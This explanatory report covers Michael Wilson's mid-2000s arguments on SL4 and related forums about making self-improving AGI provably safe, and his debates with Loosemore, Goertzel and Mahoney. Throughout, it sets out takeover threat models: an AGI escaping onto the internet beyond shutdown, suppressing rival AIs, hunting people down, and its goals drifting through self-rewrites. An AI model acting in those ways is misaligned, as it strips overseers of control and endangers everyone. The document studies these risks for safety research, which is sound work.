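# Michael Wilson on Friendly AI: his arguments on the SL4 mailing list and after

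## Who is Michael Wilson, and what was being argued about on SL4?

Michael Wilson is a UK-based software developer who wrote at length in the mid-2000s about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to reason and learn across most domains. He thought a carelessly designed AGI could kill everyone, and he spent much of his effort working out how to design one that would not. He posted most of this writing to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman intelligence and its consequences. Wilson had ties to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to build a safe AGI, and he directed research at a start-up called Bitphase AI.

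### The list and the institute

SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ranked ideas about the future by how much they startle people. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described the list as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeated discussion of the basics. Members held each other to this preference. When a discussion turned to the legal consequences of AI, Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, dismissed the subject as "SL3-", beneath the list's level. The archive is hard for outsiders to follow because members rarely stopped to explain.

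Less than six months after that first message, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. According to Timelines, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders meant to build such an AI as well as write about it. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

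"Friendly AI", with a capital F, is a technical term for an AGI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the problem as how to get any AI that can make real-world plans, including one far beyond the human level, to act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. He argued that the solution could not depend on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false, because he expected such tricks to fail in the long run, and that designers should not count on restraining the AI by force.

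One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how an AI could do enormous harm without malice. Someone asks it to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, and it converts the whole solar system into computing hardware to do so, wiping out humanity in the process. He pointed out that everyone who hears this story recognises the outcome as unfriendly, a judgement the AI lacks. He hoped that an AI that fully understood this judgement would need no cruder safeguard.

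### Why the first AGI was supposed to settle everything

The urgency on SL4 came from one kind of AGI, the seed AI, which is designed to understand and rewrite its own program. Takeoff is the stage at which the AI's improvements to itself lead to further improvements, with each version designing a better one.

Starglider gives a detailed account of takeoff in *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*, a long set of questions and answers on the science-fiction forum StarDestroyer.Net. The pseudonym is very probably Wilson's, but this is an inference, since no known page shows him making the link himself. Starglider expects the AI to improve its software by making its core reasoning more strictly rational, speeding up its code at every level and adding special-purpose modules for particular tasks. For hardware, it would first take over whatever computing power it can reach, then design better processors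 once it has access to factories. Human-level ability alone is not enough to start this process, because a person whose brain ran as a computer simulation would count as an AGI but would not know how to reprogram themselves.

In Starglider's comparison, an AI that has gone through takeoff outclasses people about as thoroughly as people outclass rabbits. If the first AGI escapes onto the internet, its makers can no longer switch it off. Whatever it wants, a rival AGI with other aims would get in the way, so it has a reason to prevent one. Wilson illustrated this with a joke about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and has no wish to compete with one that makes wingnuts. He also thought it futile to flee into space, because the AI would hunt down the refugees in case they built a competitor on board. He did not expect a war, but wrote that there might be a moment of terror or, more likely,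 confusion.

Waiting also looked unsafe. Wilson argued that genetic algorithms, which evolve programs by variation and selection, let a programmer substitute computing power for understanding. As computers get faster, people need to understand less to produce a dangerous AGI, until "hopeful fools" could do it in a basement or a university office. Starglider didn't think regulation would help either, because a researcher needs little more than a PC and a good library. The remaining option was to build a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one.

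How much of this holds depends heavily on how fast takeoff happens. SL4 writers distinguished a "soft takeoff", which leaves people time to watch, argue and pause the system, from a "hard takeoff", in which the developers might have just enough time to notice something odd. If takeoff lasts years, other groups can respond, and the first AGI has a lead but not a monopoly. Starglider expected a hard takeoff from the kind of system he was working on. He accepted that some other designs might improve slowly enough to give a warning, and that absorbing the world's knowledge could take longer than gaining raw reasoning power.

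Wilson also argued that AGI is dangerous "even if you don't accept hard and/or early takeoff". He did so in an exchange with Matt Mahoney on a mailing list sponsored by AGIRI, the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute. Mahoney imagined an AGI with all the weaknesses of a human mind, such as poor arithmetic and a small short-term memory. He observed that a human can solve more problems with pencil and paper than without, and more still with a calculator, then a computer, then control of a network of millions of computers. The AGI could extend its abilities in the same way. Wilson agreed, and added that the AGI would have these tools wired straight into its mind and might well think faster to begin with. That seems right as an argument for danger, but it does much less to show that the *first* AGI decides the outcome, because several such systems could extend their abilities at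 the same time.

The two men also agreed that the problem was unforgiving because the programmers have to get Friendliness right, and so does the AGI when it builds its successor, and so does the successor. Wilson thought that any flaw the AGI did not quickly correct would probably move its goals away from anything humans want, so he put great weight on the design of the first version.

### Arguments about minds and about builders

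SL4's members also discussed dangers other than extinction. In the autumn of 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom shared an essay on how evolution could appear to progress yet lead to a terrible future, and the discussion turned to whether minds without subjective experience would outperform minds that have it. Wilson was sure they would. He regarded qualia (the felt character of a colour or a pain) as a product of flawed human introspection, and held that a purely rational reasoner would reach its goals more efficiently on the same hardware. Jeff Medina objected that the blind are no fitter than the sighted, so losing an experience brings no advantage. Wilson thought this misunderstood his argument. He meant removing the whole human apparatus of biases, mental blocks and self-images, and he thought a mind built without it would see *more* of its own workings.

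But he did not recommend the change. He argued that empathy no longer works without qualia, because nothing connects another person's experience with one's own, and that most human morality grew out of that connection. Another member, Sebastian Hagen, said that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after moving into a computer. Wilson replied that this was exactly what worried him, because such minds could end up filling the universe with selfish replicators. He wanted nobody to be able to make the change unless everyone it might affect understood and approved.

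A year later the question was who could build an AGI at all. On a smaller list called "seedaiwannabees", Wilson had written that he would not be surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius" of an architect, perhaps with a team to carry out instructions. He thought AGI designs were too hard to explain and could not be divided into parts for people to work on separately. Justin Corwin disagreed and brought the argument to SL4 in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees* (2005). He gave Google as a counterexample. Its two founders had the original idea, but other people designed the file system and the computing clusters that determined what the company could do. He added that a lone designer gets stuck and makes conceptual mistakes. Corwin has the stronger argument about ordinary engineering, and his point about mistakes should have troubled Wilson more than most people,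 because Wilson saw so little room for error. Starglider later gave the milder advice to join a team if there is one and work alone if there is not.

### Wilson's working life

This report assumes that Starglider is Wilson wherever it relies on the FAQ. Starglider started with game AI and small prototypes as a teenager, and took all the AI and psychology modules he could during a computer science degree. He committed himself to AI in about 2003 because he considered the arrival of machine intelligence perhaps the most important event in the planet's history, though he thought the decision would probably ruin his finances. He spent much of 2003 and 2004 on mailing lists, including SL4. Wilson was certainly posting there under his own name by 1 October 2004.

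Starglider says he was a research associate at the Singularity Institute from "late 2004 to late 2005ish". The institute moved from the Atlanta area to California in February 2005, but Wilson seems not to have gone with it, since Corwin mentions that September that Wilson is in the UK. In the exchange Corwin quotes, Wilson also claims a reasonable amount of commercial software experience, "leading and following", and says he has tried to design an AGI collaboratively and found that it does not work. By the time of the FAQ he was no longer involved with the institute, though he wished it well. Some of his disagreements with Yudkowsky dated from his time there.

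Wilson signed a message in his exchange with Mahoney as Director of Research and Development, Bitphase AI Ltd. The archived copy has no date. It is unclear who founded the company or what became of it.

The FAQ is the only source on the work itself, and it does not name the company. Starglider calls himself technical director of a small UK start-up that was developing an automated software engineering system, meaning software that does part of the work of writing software. A research grant funded the first two years, which let him do fairly open-ended research on general AI. The work then narrowed towards a product that could sell, and consulting, about half of it on AI, provided the funding. After six years of research and development, the product was close to market. General AI remained a later aim, for which he said he would need more money and more good staff.

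Starglider says the company has existed for five years. If he was writing in 2009, it began in about 2004, so his year with the institute probably fell within the company's early, grant-funded period.

### Who wrote the FAQ, and when

The evidence that Starglider is Wilson is circumstantial but good. Both lived in the UK, posted on SL4 in 2004 and ran research at a small AI company. Both despise genetic algorithms as a route to AGI. Both use "normative" for ideally rational thinking and insist that it is better than human thinking. When they discuss editing a mind, both cite the "outlooks" in Greg Egan's fiction, which are a sort of software overlay for the personality.

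Starglider also says that he likes the term "causally clean", which is Wilson's term for the structural property a design needs if anyone is to verify its goals. This suggests that Starglider is Wilson, but not strongly, because Yudkowsky had already titled a section of his 2001 book "Cleanly Causal Goal Systems", and anyone who knew the institute's writings well might have arrived at the phrase. The position at the Singularity Institute is also weak evidence, because its title and dates come from the FAQ itself.

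The archived FAQ is undated, but the second half of 2009 fits best. One person who replied to it joined the forum on 6 July 2009, so that reply can't be older. Starglider mentions a recent forum thread called "Robots Learn to Lie", and Neatorama's *The Robopocalypse Approaches* (2009) ran a story under that headline on 20 August. The headline is weak evidence by itself, because it had already circulated in January 2008, when *Robots Learn To Lie*, by the Slashdot user garlicnation, relayed a report of robots that signalled food when they had found poison. But Starglider also says that he chose his career six years earlier and was busiest on the lists in 2003 and 2004, which also suggests a date of about 2009.

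### What kind of record this is

No published paper by Wilson or public demonstration of his software has been found. His views appear in list posts and forum answers, which he wrote quickly and usually to argue with someone. In his October 2004 SL4 message, he replies in turn to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and half a dozen others, so a claim about the nature of morality can appear a few lines from a joke about tentacle monsters. Starglider describes most of the FAQ as personal opinion, and says his forum posts on why AIs tend to turn against humanity do not compare with a proper essay or paper.

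This matters most for the technical claims. Wilson reports "some modest success" in using narrow AI (AI for specific tasks) to help design AGI, but he describes no system or test that a reader could check. Starglider himself told beginners to accept an algorithm as useful only if they saw a fully described example of it doing something useful, and he complained that the Singularity Institute had produced too few publications and demonstrations. He planned to make some "really impressive demos", but worried that they would inspire more people to build unsafe AI.

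## Which AGI designs did Wilson think could be made safe?

Wilson thought an AGI could be made safe only if it reasoned by exact rules, which would let its designers show in advance that its goals would stay within set bounds however often it rewrote itself. He called this structural verification. He rejected evolved programs and neural networks as unsafe, although he expected either could produce a working AGI.

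### Goals that stay within bounds

Wilson set out the requirement on SL4 on 20 September 2005. The AI's "optimisation targets", meaning the outcomes the whole system works to bring about, must not drift out of a certain region. He described this as a very limited kind of predictability, because designers need not foresee what the AI will think or do. A chess programmer can't predict the program's moves but knows that it will try to win. Wilson wanted roughly the same knowledge about a system that can also rewrite the part of itself that sets its goal.

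He demanded this much because analysis suggested that a goal system changes unpredictably unless it is strongly constrained. He also thought that people who feel sure something will work, but can't give a technical argument for it, are usually wrong. If structural verification turned out to be impossible, he would "maybe" accept an AGI that relied on the best probabilistic methods available, but he thought it might make sense to enhance human intelligence first. He complained that many researchers dismissed enhancement too quickly so that they could get on with the "fun stuff" of designing an AGI.

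Wilson said the work was far from finished. Yudkowsky and others had spent a fair amount of time on the theory, and Wilson thought verification was probably possible for an AGI with unlimited computing power. Real computers are limited, so the critical question was whether any practical design could meet the same requirements. He was working on this question and knew of nobody else who was.

A month later Richard Loosemore, an SL4 member who thought it made no sense to talk of proofs about an AGI's behaviour, told Wilson that he had no workable theory of Friendly AI. Wilson admitted this and said he wasn't developing one. He relied on the Singularity Institute for the theory and believed it was making steady progress. His optimism is hard to assess because he was looking for a practical design that would satisfy a theory nobody had yet completed.

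### "Bayesian from the ground up" and "causally clean"

Wilson wrote that any system open to this sort of verification must be "Bayesian from the ground up". A Bayesian reasoner gives each belief a probability and updates it, when evidence arrives, by Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence and the bar means "given". Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that a server is broken. A broken server fails to answer a message 90% of the time, and a working one 10% of the time. If the server doesn't answer, the chance that it is broken rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Wilson wanted this kind of reasoning at every level of the system. He did not insist that the AI choose its actions by expected utility, which means scoring each possible outcome, weighting the score by the outcome's probability and taking the action with the highest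 total.

Starglider's FAQ explains more of the reasoning. Wilson ended his SL4 post of 1 October 2004 with a link to a page named "Starglider" on the list's wiki, which is another sign that he is Starglider. Starglider insists that an AI must keep the probability of an event separate from its desirability. He says that neural networks tend to mix the two because the channels that carry them aren't strictly separated. An AI with this fault might expect rain partly because it wanted rain. His minimum test for a goal system is that its preferences are transitive, meaning that an AI that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. People often fail this test. An AI that failed it would have no consistent ranking of outcomes for anyone to verify.

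"Causally clean" is harder to define. Wilson calls it a structural property without explaining further, and Starglider concedes that the term probably confuses anyone who isn't already deeply familiar with the problem. The best clue comes later in Wilson's post, where he says that the design must constrain how components can interact as the designer combines them, so that any set of rational components joined in a rational framework forms a system that is still rational. "Causally clean" therefore probably means that one part of the system can affect another only through channels the designers have allowed. For example, a change to the AI's memory couldn't alter its goals as a side effect.

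A property like that would be valuable because it could survive rewriting. Designers could show that the original AI is within bounds, and that any permitted rewrite of an AI within bounds keeps it there. It would follow by induction that the AI stays within bounds through any number of permitted rewrites. Wilson doesn't spell out this argument, but it's the most natural way to get from his remark about components to a guarantee that lasts through takeoff.

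Wilson's argument is weakest where it relies on the word "rational", by which he said he meant "something specific and moderately complicated" that he had no space to describe fully. He was just as brief about the techniques his design would use. When he first accepted these constraints, they seemed to rule out every powerful method he knew, including improved genetic algorithms, neural networks that change their own wiring, and "stochastic codelets", small pieces of code that run partly at random. After some research he believed he had found acceptable and even superior replacements for all of them. He didn't name the replacements, and said he would defend this claim only as a personal opinion.

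Wilson favoured probabilistic *logic*, which is reasoning about uncertain things by exact rules. He objected to probabilistic *methods*, by which he meant problem-solving techniques that don't reliably obey constraints or can't guarantee a minimum standard of performance. His AI could be very unsure whether it would rain tomorrow, but it had to follow its own rules every time. He compared this to the difference between "hard" and "soft" real-time software. A car's airbag controller must meet its deadline every time, whereas a video player can occasionally miss one and just drop a frame.

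### Evolved programs and neural networks

In October 2004, Wilson argued that genetic algorithms let programmers substitute computing power for understanding. He thought a general-purpose optimiser was only moderately hard to write. The much harder part was its inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that let a learner draw useful conclusions from limited evidence. He expected most people who set out to build an AGI to write the optimiser and a little of the bias, and to let evolution supply the rest. Doing so, he wrote, would "hopelessly break any Friendliness system they have".

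He didn't say why in that post, but a plausible reason is that evolution selects programs by their test scores, and two programs with very different goals can earn the same score. Nobody wrote the winning program, so nobody can point to the part that holds its goals and show that it is right. Wilson told Loosemore that he had used the method himself, in a problem solver with enhanced genetic algorithms. It was one of several small prototypes he had built to explore different architectures.

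Starglider argues in more detail against connectionist systems, such as neural networks, which consist of simple units whose behaviour is learned. He thinks it is generally impossible to prove that such a system's goals will stay stable. One obstacle is the "meta-goal", a goal about goals, such as keeping one's current goals through a rewrite. Starglider says that meta-goals are "incredibly hard to just specify" in a connectionist system, and harder still to connect reliably to what they are supposed to refer to. He thinks that in a transparent design they are no harder than ordinary goals and sometimes easier. This makes sense because the AI could find its own goals written in its program, whereas a goal about human happiness has to refer to something in the outside world.

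Wilson allowed that the makers of a neural network might offer a statistical guarantee about how the current version would behave, though he thought few would attempt even that. He expected the guarantee to fail very quickly once the system could modify itself directly. The makers could forbid it to do so, but Wilson said that nobody could reliably enforce such a ban and still have a useful AGI. He gave no argument for this, though much of his case depends on it.

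Wilson thought connectionist designs might still work. He considered it entirely possible to build an AGI without understanding it, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. If verifiable designs were the only route to AGI, he wrote, "we'd sleep a lot safer at night". He also had no objection to emergence (behaviour of the whole system that nobody can feasibly work out from its parts) as long as it stayed within the bounds on the AI's goals.

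If someone did build an unverified AGI, Wilson hoped it would be a simulation of a human brain. He preferred that brain-simulation researchers succeed before people using genetic algorithms or building neural networks from scratch. He thought an AI that closely copied the brain was a little less likely to kill everyone, even compared with a symbolic AI (one that reasons with explicit symbols and rules) that had no special safety features. But he also called the brain a "horrible mess" and thought an AGI that copied it would probably be unfriendly.

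Wilson preferred rational AGI partly because he thought its developers would be easier to persuade. He reasoned that if such a project was going well, someone like the Singularity Institute might convince the researchers to add safety measures. With a successful neural network, someone would have to tell the makers that their project was "fundamentally and unalterably unsafe" and that they should destroy the code, and he didn't expect them to listen.

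He acknowledged that his favoured design also had a serious drawback. He expected it to take off too fast for anyone to notice, so its makers would have to rely on software kill-switches rather than on watching it. He thought this was safer overall because it would force them to take safety seriously. That argument is weak because it assumes that careful people will build the system, and a careless team would face the same fast takeoff without having taken precautions.

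### The exchange with Mahoney

Wilson told Matt Mahoney on the AGIRI mailing list that if a fully formal theory of Friendly AI proved impossibly difficult, researchers might have to settle for some form of probabilistic verification, a middle way between proof and trial and error. Mahoney replied that a hybrid approach was still risky. Wilson agreed, since he considered any seed AI inherently risky, and wrote that "all we can do is compare levels of risk."

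Mahoney and Wilson were partly talking about different things. Mahoney asked whether "hybrid" meant an AGI with access to conventional computing, but Wilson was referring to the theory that designers use to check the AI, whatever the AI itself consists of. With a hybrid theory, designers prove some constraints outright, which narrows the range of possible behaviour. They then use a probability calculation, perhaps with experimental evidence, to show that the AI is very likely to stay Friendly within that range.

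Wilson also thought that formal and informal controls could work together inside the AI, and that if designers understood what they were doing, the mixture would be much better than informal controls alone. But a careless mixture could be worse than having no formal controls. An AI that can analyse and transform its whole program might override the little protection a typical neural network gets from its parts affecting each other only locally.

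He worried mainly that the probability calculation would have to remain valid as the AI changed itself. Any significant uncertainty at each rewrite would compound until the theory was useless. He added that people are prone to serious mistakes when they reason about probabilities, even with formal methods.

Wilson gives no figures, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of moving the AI's goals out of bounds, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. The chance of no error after *n* rewrites is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 rewrites and less than 1% after 5,000.

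The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the AI catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they affect the next version, the chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites rises to about 90%. If the risk halves with every rewrite because each version is a better engineer than the last, the total risk never exceeds about 0.2%. The errors also may not be independent. If the only danger is a single mistake in the original theory, and there is a 0.1% chance that the mistake exists, the AI has a 99.9% chance of getting through any number of rewrites.

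Wilson recognised that correction matters, but he pointed out that the AGI can repair a flaw only if it has an accurate description of what the theory was supposed to achieve. An AI whose goals have already changed may also see nothing to repair. The compounding argument is therefore a good reason not to accept a small, constant risk at every rewrite. It doesn't show that probabilistic methods must fail, and Wilson didn't claim that they must. He referred Mahoney to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for ways to reduce the risk, but maintained that provable Friendliness would be better if anyone could achieve it.

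### What could go wrong with a proof

A valid proof would leave no risk at each rewrite, so no risk would compound. But people make mistakes in proofs, and that risk resembles the risk of a single mistake in the original theory. It has the advantage of not growing with each rewrite, but any mistake may be there from the start.

Starglider expected the final decision to switch on a Friendly AI to sound something like "we've been checking the proofs for six months now without finding any more errors". A forum member called Kwizard found this unnerving and asked for a more concrete way to decide when to stop checking, since somebody else might build an unfriendly AI in the meantime. Starglider agreed that there was a trade-off but had no rule for settling it. He suggested that the unfinished AGI could help with the checking, as far as its makers could let it without risking an early takeoff.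 His own design would also have a "cautious" mode for self-modification, which would check that each new version did the same things as the old one, in case the proof methods were wrong. Wilson likewise wanted "many layers of redundancy" on top of a proof.

Proving that an AI's goals will remain stable does not show that they are good. Wilson separated the structure that keeps goals stable from the question of what the goals should be, which Yudkowsky's Collective Volition was one attempt to answer. When a forum member asked whether a Friendly AI might hunt people down and upload them into a computer-generated heaven, Starglider called this a failure of goal design and said its likelihood depends on the designer's competence. Structural verification would not prevent such a failure, and would make the AI pursue the bad goal more reliably. Starglider also thought that more complex goals would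 be harder to verify, which suggests that designers might feel some pressure to choose goals that are too simple.

Bugs in the program were also a concern. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building an AGI called Novamente, observed in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs* (2005) that without automated methods for checking software, it is hard to be sure that bugs aren't stopping a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. Such methods seemed to him to be a prerequisite for safe AGI, and he thought they were still far off.

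### How AI developed instead

Starglider thought that existing hardware was almost certainly good enough for AGI and that somebody might build one at any time through pure insight. Wilson had earlier argued that verifiable AGIs would run more efficiently than brain-like ones because they would resemble ordinary software, which computers are designed to run. Nobody has had the insight, so the claim about hardware remains untested. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that need enormous computing power. This is the opposite of what Wilson hoped for, but it fits his warning of October 2004 fairly well, because companies used computing power to make up for what they didn't understand, though mostly by training neural networks rather than running genetic algorithms, and in huge data centres rather than basements.

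Starglider also thought it "fortunate" that no connectionist AGI project he had come across had prioritized teaching its AI to program. That reassurance no longer holds, since neural networks now write a great deal of software and do some AI research.

These systems don't yet improve themselves in the way Wilson feared most, by reading and redesigning their own networks as a seed AI would. They mainly write code and run experiments that help people train the next model. This counts against Starglider's claim that an AGI must be free to modify itself directly to be useful, at least for systems at their present level. But he also expected most AGIs to have weaker feedback loops that could eventually give them enough programming ability to start a takeoff, and AI that helps build its successor looks like an early form of such a loop.

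He was too pessimistic about whether the builders of neural networks would acknowledge the danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" that work. The signatories do not offer to shut down their projects and destroy the code, which Starglider thought safety would require.

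No one can yet give the kind of assurance Wilson wanted. Engineers can prove some things about ordinary software, such as that a program never makes a certain kind of memory error, because the error has a precise definition and people can read the program line by line. No one has an equally precise definition of what it means for a large neural network's goal to stay within bounds, and the network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

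## How did Wilson answer Loosemore and Goertzel?

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel both doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Loosemore thought nobody could predict an intelligent system's behavior from the rules its parts follow. Goertzel came to think that researchers should build early AGIs, teach them well and study what they do. Wilson rejected most of Loosemore's case. He criticized Goertzel less harshly and preferred his approach to relying on emergence alone.

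### Loosemore's argument from complex systems

Loosemore (2005) addressed the argument in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* to Yudkowsky, but it applied equally to Wilson's plan for an AGI that was Bayesian from the ground up. He began with systems made of many simple, similar parts that send each other messages and adapt. Most of these behave chaotically, and some lock into one state. A few settle into orderly behaviour that nobody seems able to derive mathematically from the rules of the parts. Loosemore called these Complex Systems, with a capital C to distinguish them from systems that are merely complicated.

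Loosemore's example was Conway's Game of Life, which runs by itself once somebody has chosen a starting position. It uses a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules produce patterns that few people would guess from them. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears after four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. A "glider gun" produces new gliders for ever. Loosemore asked whether anyone could find equations that derive a description of every regular form in Life from its rules. He thought that no such equations exist.

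Loosemore accused AGI designers of ignoring this gap between parts and whole. He said they want a system whose overall reasoning is Bayesian, so they build it from parts that follow Bayesian rules and assume the whole will too. He thought such a system might run well for a while on a few tidy pieces of knowledge from its programmer, then gradually seize up. He compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, which looks flat if you examine only a small patch.

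The next day, Loosemore allowed that the Bayesian core might be as predictable as ordinary software, but he expected trouble from the machinery an AGI needs to form its own concepts, connect them to things it senses and keep revising them as it learns. He said that whenever people had added adaptive machinery of this kind, the system had become chaotic, dead or complex. He called an AGI that was Bayesian both in its parts and as a whole "an utter freak", and saw no reason to believe in one before somebody built it. He wanted to see a working system form new and increasingly abstract concepts, in fields far from its original programming, without any component likely to make it complex.

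Loosemore argued that if working AGIs are complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be Friendly. He left open "other indications of Friendliness" but didn't say what they were. He also didn't claim that a Bayesian AGI had to be complex. In a postscript in Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he wrote only that the signs were overwhelming, and that it would be "extraordinarily interesting" if they turned out to be wrong.

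### Wilson's reply

In *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Wilson (2005) thought the debate had passed the point of diminishing returns, but he set out his position in twelve points to prevent confusion. He agreed with Loosemore that designers would fail if they tried to predict much more than the AI's goals. He disagreed that one can infer nothing reliable about a system from its parts. His design would restrict how the parts interact so that rational parts always made a rational whole. He said one could reasonably call the resulting structure "fractal", presumably because each whole could serve as a part of a larger one.

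Wilson also argued that a system could be complex in some respects and simple in others, and he thought plenty of existing technology was already like this. He gave no example, but an electronic stock exchange is one. Nobody can derive tomorrow's prices from the rules of the exchange, yet its software can ensure that every sale has a buyer.

The Game of Life supports Wilson here more than Loosemore seems to have noticed. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so no pattern, even one nobody has discovered, can spread faster than one cell per step. But Life can also run any computer program, given a suitable starting position, so no procedure can tell for every starting position whether all the cells will eventually die. Loosemore was right that no general formula will answer every question about Life. People can still prove particular things about it, though,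 and Wilson wanted to prove only that an AI's goals stay within bounds. Neither man showed whether that is more like proving the speed limit or predicting which patterns die out, though a goal is much harder to define than a speed.

Wilson's point about the brain helped him less. He accepted that the brain is a complex system and that emergence would be a useful idea for studying it, but he thought the brain was a poor model for an AGI whose goals somebody had to verify. He may have been right, but in 2005 the brain was the only working general intelligence anyone could examine, and it was an example in Loosemore's favor.

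Wilson was rudest about complexity theory itself, which he thought had produced a lot of hype, a little interesting mathematics and very few useful predictions in other fields. He repeated a critic's joke that Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* would have been fine under the title "Fun With Graph Paper". He admitted that his opinion rested on "coverage in the science press" and that evidence could easily change it, but added that nobody had met Yudkowsky's challenge to show the theory doing something useful.

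Loosemore had refused Yudkowsky's demand for a predictive equation because he thought it missed the point, since he was arguing that people can't derive such systems' behaviour from their parts. This is a fair answer, but it leaves Loosemore relying on a trend among the systems that complexity researchers had studied. Researchers interested in surprising behaviour may well choose systems that surprise them, while engineers also build systems with many interacting parts and often choose designs that avoid surprises. Loosemore's best response is that an AGI must learn far more freely than ordinary software, and Wilson's twelve points don't explain how his rational framework would hold while the AI formed new concepts.

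### The demand for a working system

The two men argued again in October, when Loosemore proposed to search for good designs by experiment. He wanted software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer produce 100 cognitive systems with different local mechanisms, feed them the same data and compare their behaviour, all within a week. The plan follows from his theory. If nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole from the parts, researchers have to try many sets of parts and see what happens.

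In *Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) didn't think people could invent designs that fast. A hundred designs in a week would have to be very simple or very similar, so the search would be too coarse to find much or would take far too long. The approach might work if intelligence came in separate modules and somebody had already built all of them, but then building the modules would be the hard part. He also denied that the idea was new. Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of handwritten rules of thumb in Eurisko, a program that modified itself, and Wilson said researchers usually fall back on trial and error when a system disappoints them.

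Loosemore asked when Wilson had last built a complete AGI and tested whether it stayed stable as it learned. Wilson said that of course he hadn't, "yet; I'm working on it", and that this was an impossible standard because nobody had built one. He was right, but a much smaller program could have tested part of the dispute. If Wilson had shown one that formed new concepts while provably keeping to its constraints, he would have answered a good deal of Loosemore's argument.

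Wilson had said in September that he was working on a practical experiment or demonstration, but that it would take some time and he wished he had more resources for it. Starglider's FAQ, probably written about four years later, still describes impressive demonstrations as yet to come. Loosemore later cited two of his papers, from 2007 and 2011, as the published form of his argument. In 2005 neither man had a result that could settle the matter, and Wilson had the greater need for one because he was promising a stronger kind of safety.

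Wilson did find part of Loosemore's plan reasonable. It reminded him of experiments Goertzel had long favoured, which would study how an AGI's goals change.

### How Goertzel meant to keep Novamente safe

Goertzel's AI system and the company that developed it were both called Novamente. In an early essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel proposed that some ways of organising an AI's values were more likely than others to survive as it repeatedly made itself more intelligent. He wanted to instil those values through both programming and teaching from experience, and used Novamente as an example. Reason (2007) described his plan to put self-improving AIs into virtual worlds such as Second Life, as babies or pets that people would enjoy playing with and teaching.

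Goertzel carried this approach over to OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente. According to radical_negative_one, in *Ben Goertzel*, the Singularity Institute and Novamente funded the project in 2008, while Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute. He still disagreed with the institute's arguments about Friendly AI.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explain how OpenCog's goals were supposed to work. Programmers give the system one or more "top goals", and it works out subgoals for itself. These explicit goals govern a large share of what it does, but it also acts spontaneously and can acquire implicit goals from its habits. Goertzel and Pitt suggest checking that spontaneous behaviour isn't likely to damage the rest of the goal system.

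A human player would teach the AI morality in a shared virtual world by rewarding or scolding it and explaining why. The AI would start out biased towards seeking its teacher's approval and gradually draw general lessons from particular episodes. Goertzel and Pitt thought it should learn to share with its peers before it was taught about abstract justice. They also wanted the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved.

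Much of this was still a plan in 2012. OpenCog's characters had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing their uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt say they hadn't chosen the social goals specifically to promote friendliness.

Goertzel and Pitt agreed with Wilson on one important point, that an AGI shouldn't copy the way people handle goals. They preferred explicit goals because people often behave badly, especially with unchecked power, and because it is hard to predict what would happen to a humanlike goal system in a much more intelligent mind. But they warned that other processes in the system could stop an AI from pursuing its explicit goals.

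### What Wilson thought of Goertzel's approach

A search of SL4 for 2004 to 2006 found no post in which Wilson examines Novamente's design, though the search index is incomplete. His twelve points do respond to a definition by Goertzel, which Wilson quotes at the top. Goertzel called a whole system's behaviour unpredictably emergent if people could in principle predict it from the parts, but only with an extremely large amount of computation.

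This is a weaker claim than Loosemore's. Loosemore thought the whole couldn't be derived from its parts, while Goertzel thought deriving it would take too much work. Wilson could accept Goertzel's kind of emergence, since proving a limit on a system can take much less work than predicting everything it does. Goertzel also suggested that an intelligence with limited resources might need algorithms that use chance, and pointed out that such algorithms don't always produce emergence. Wilson agreed, but said that the two tended to go together in practice.

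Wilson gave his only direct verdict on Goertzel's approach on the AGIRI mailing list. He wrote that hybrid approaches, "e.g. what Ben's probably envisioning", were almost certainly better than theories based on emergence. This was faint praise, and Wilson was partly guessing what Goertzel had in mind. The hybrid he meant was his own fallback of checking an AI with a mixture of proof and probability.

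In the same message, Wilson said that informal methods are much easier to make safe in an AI's learning and reasoning than in the mechanisms that control it. By that standard, he could have tolerated much of OpenCog, which uses probabilistic logic alongside several other methods. Its goals would probably have worried him more, because if an AI can pick up goals from its habits, a designer can't find all its goals by reading the list of top ones.

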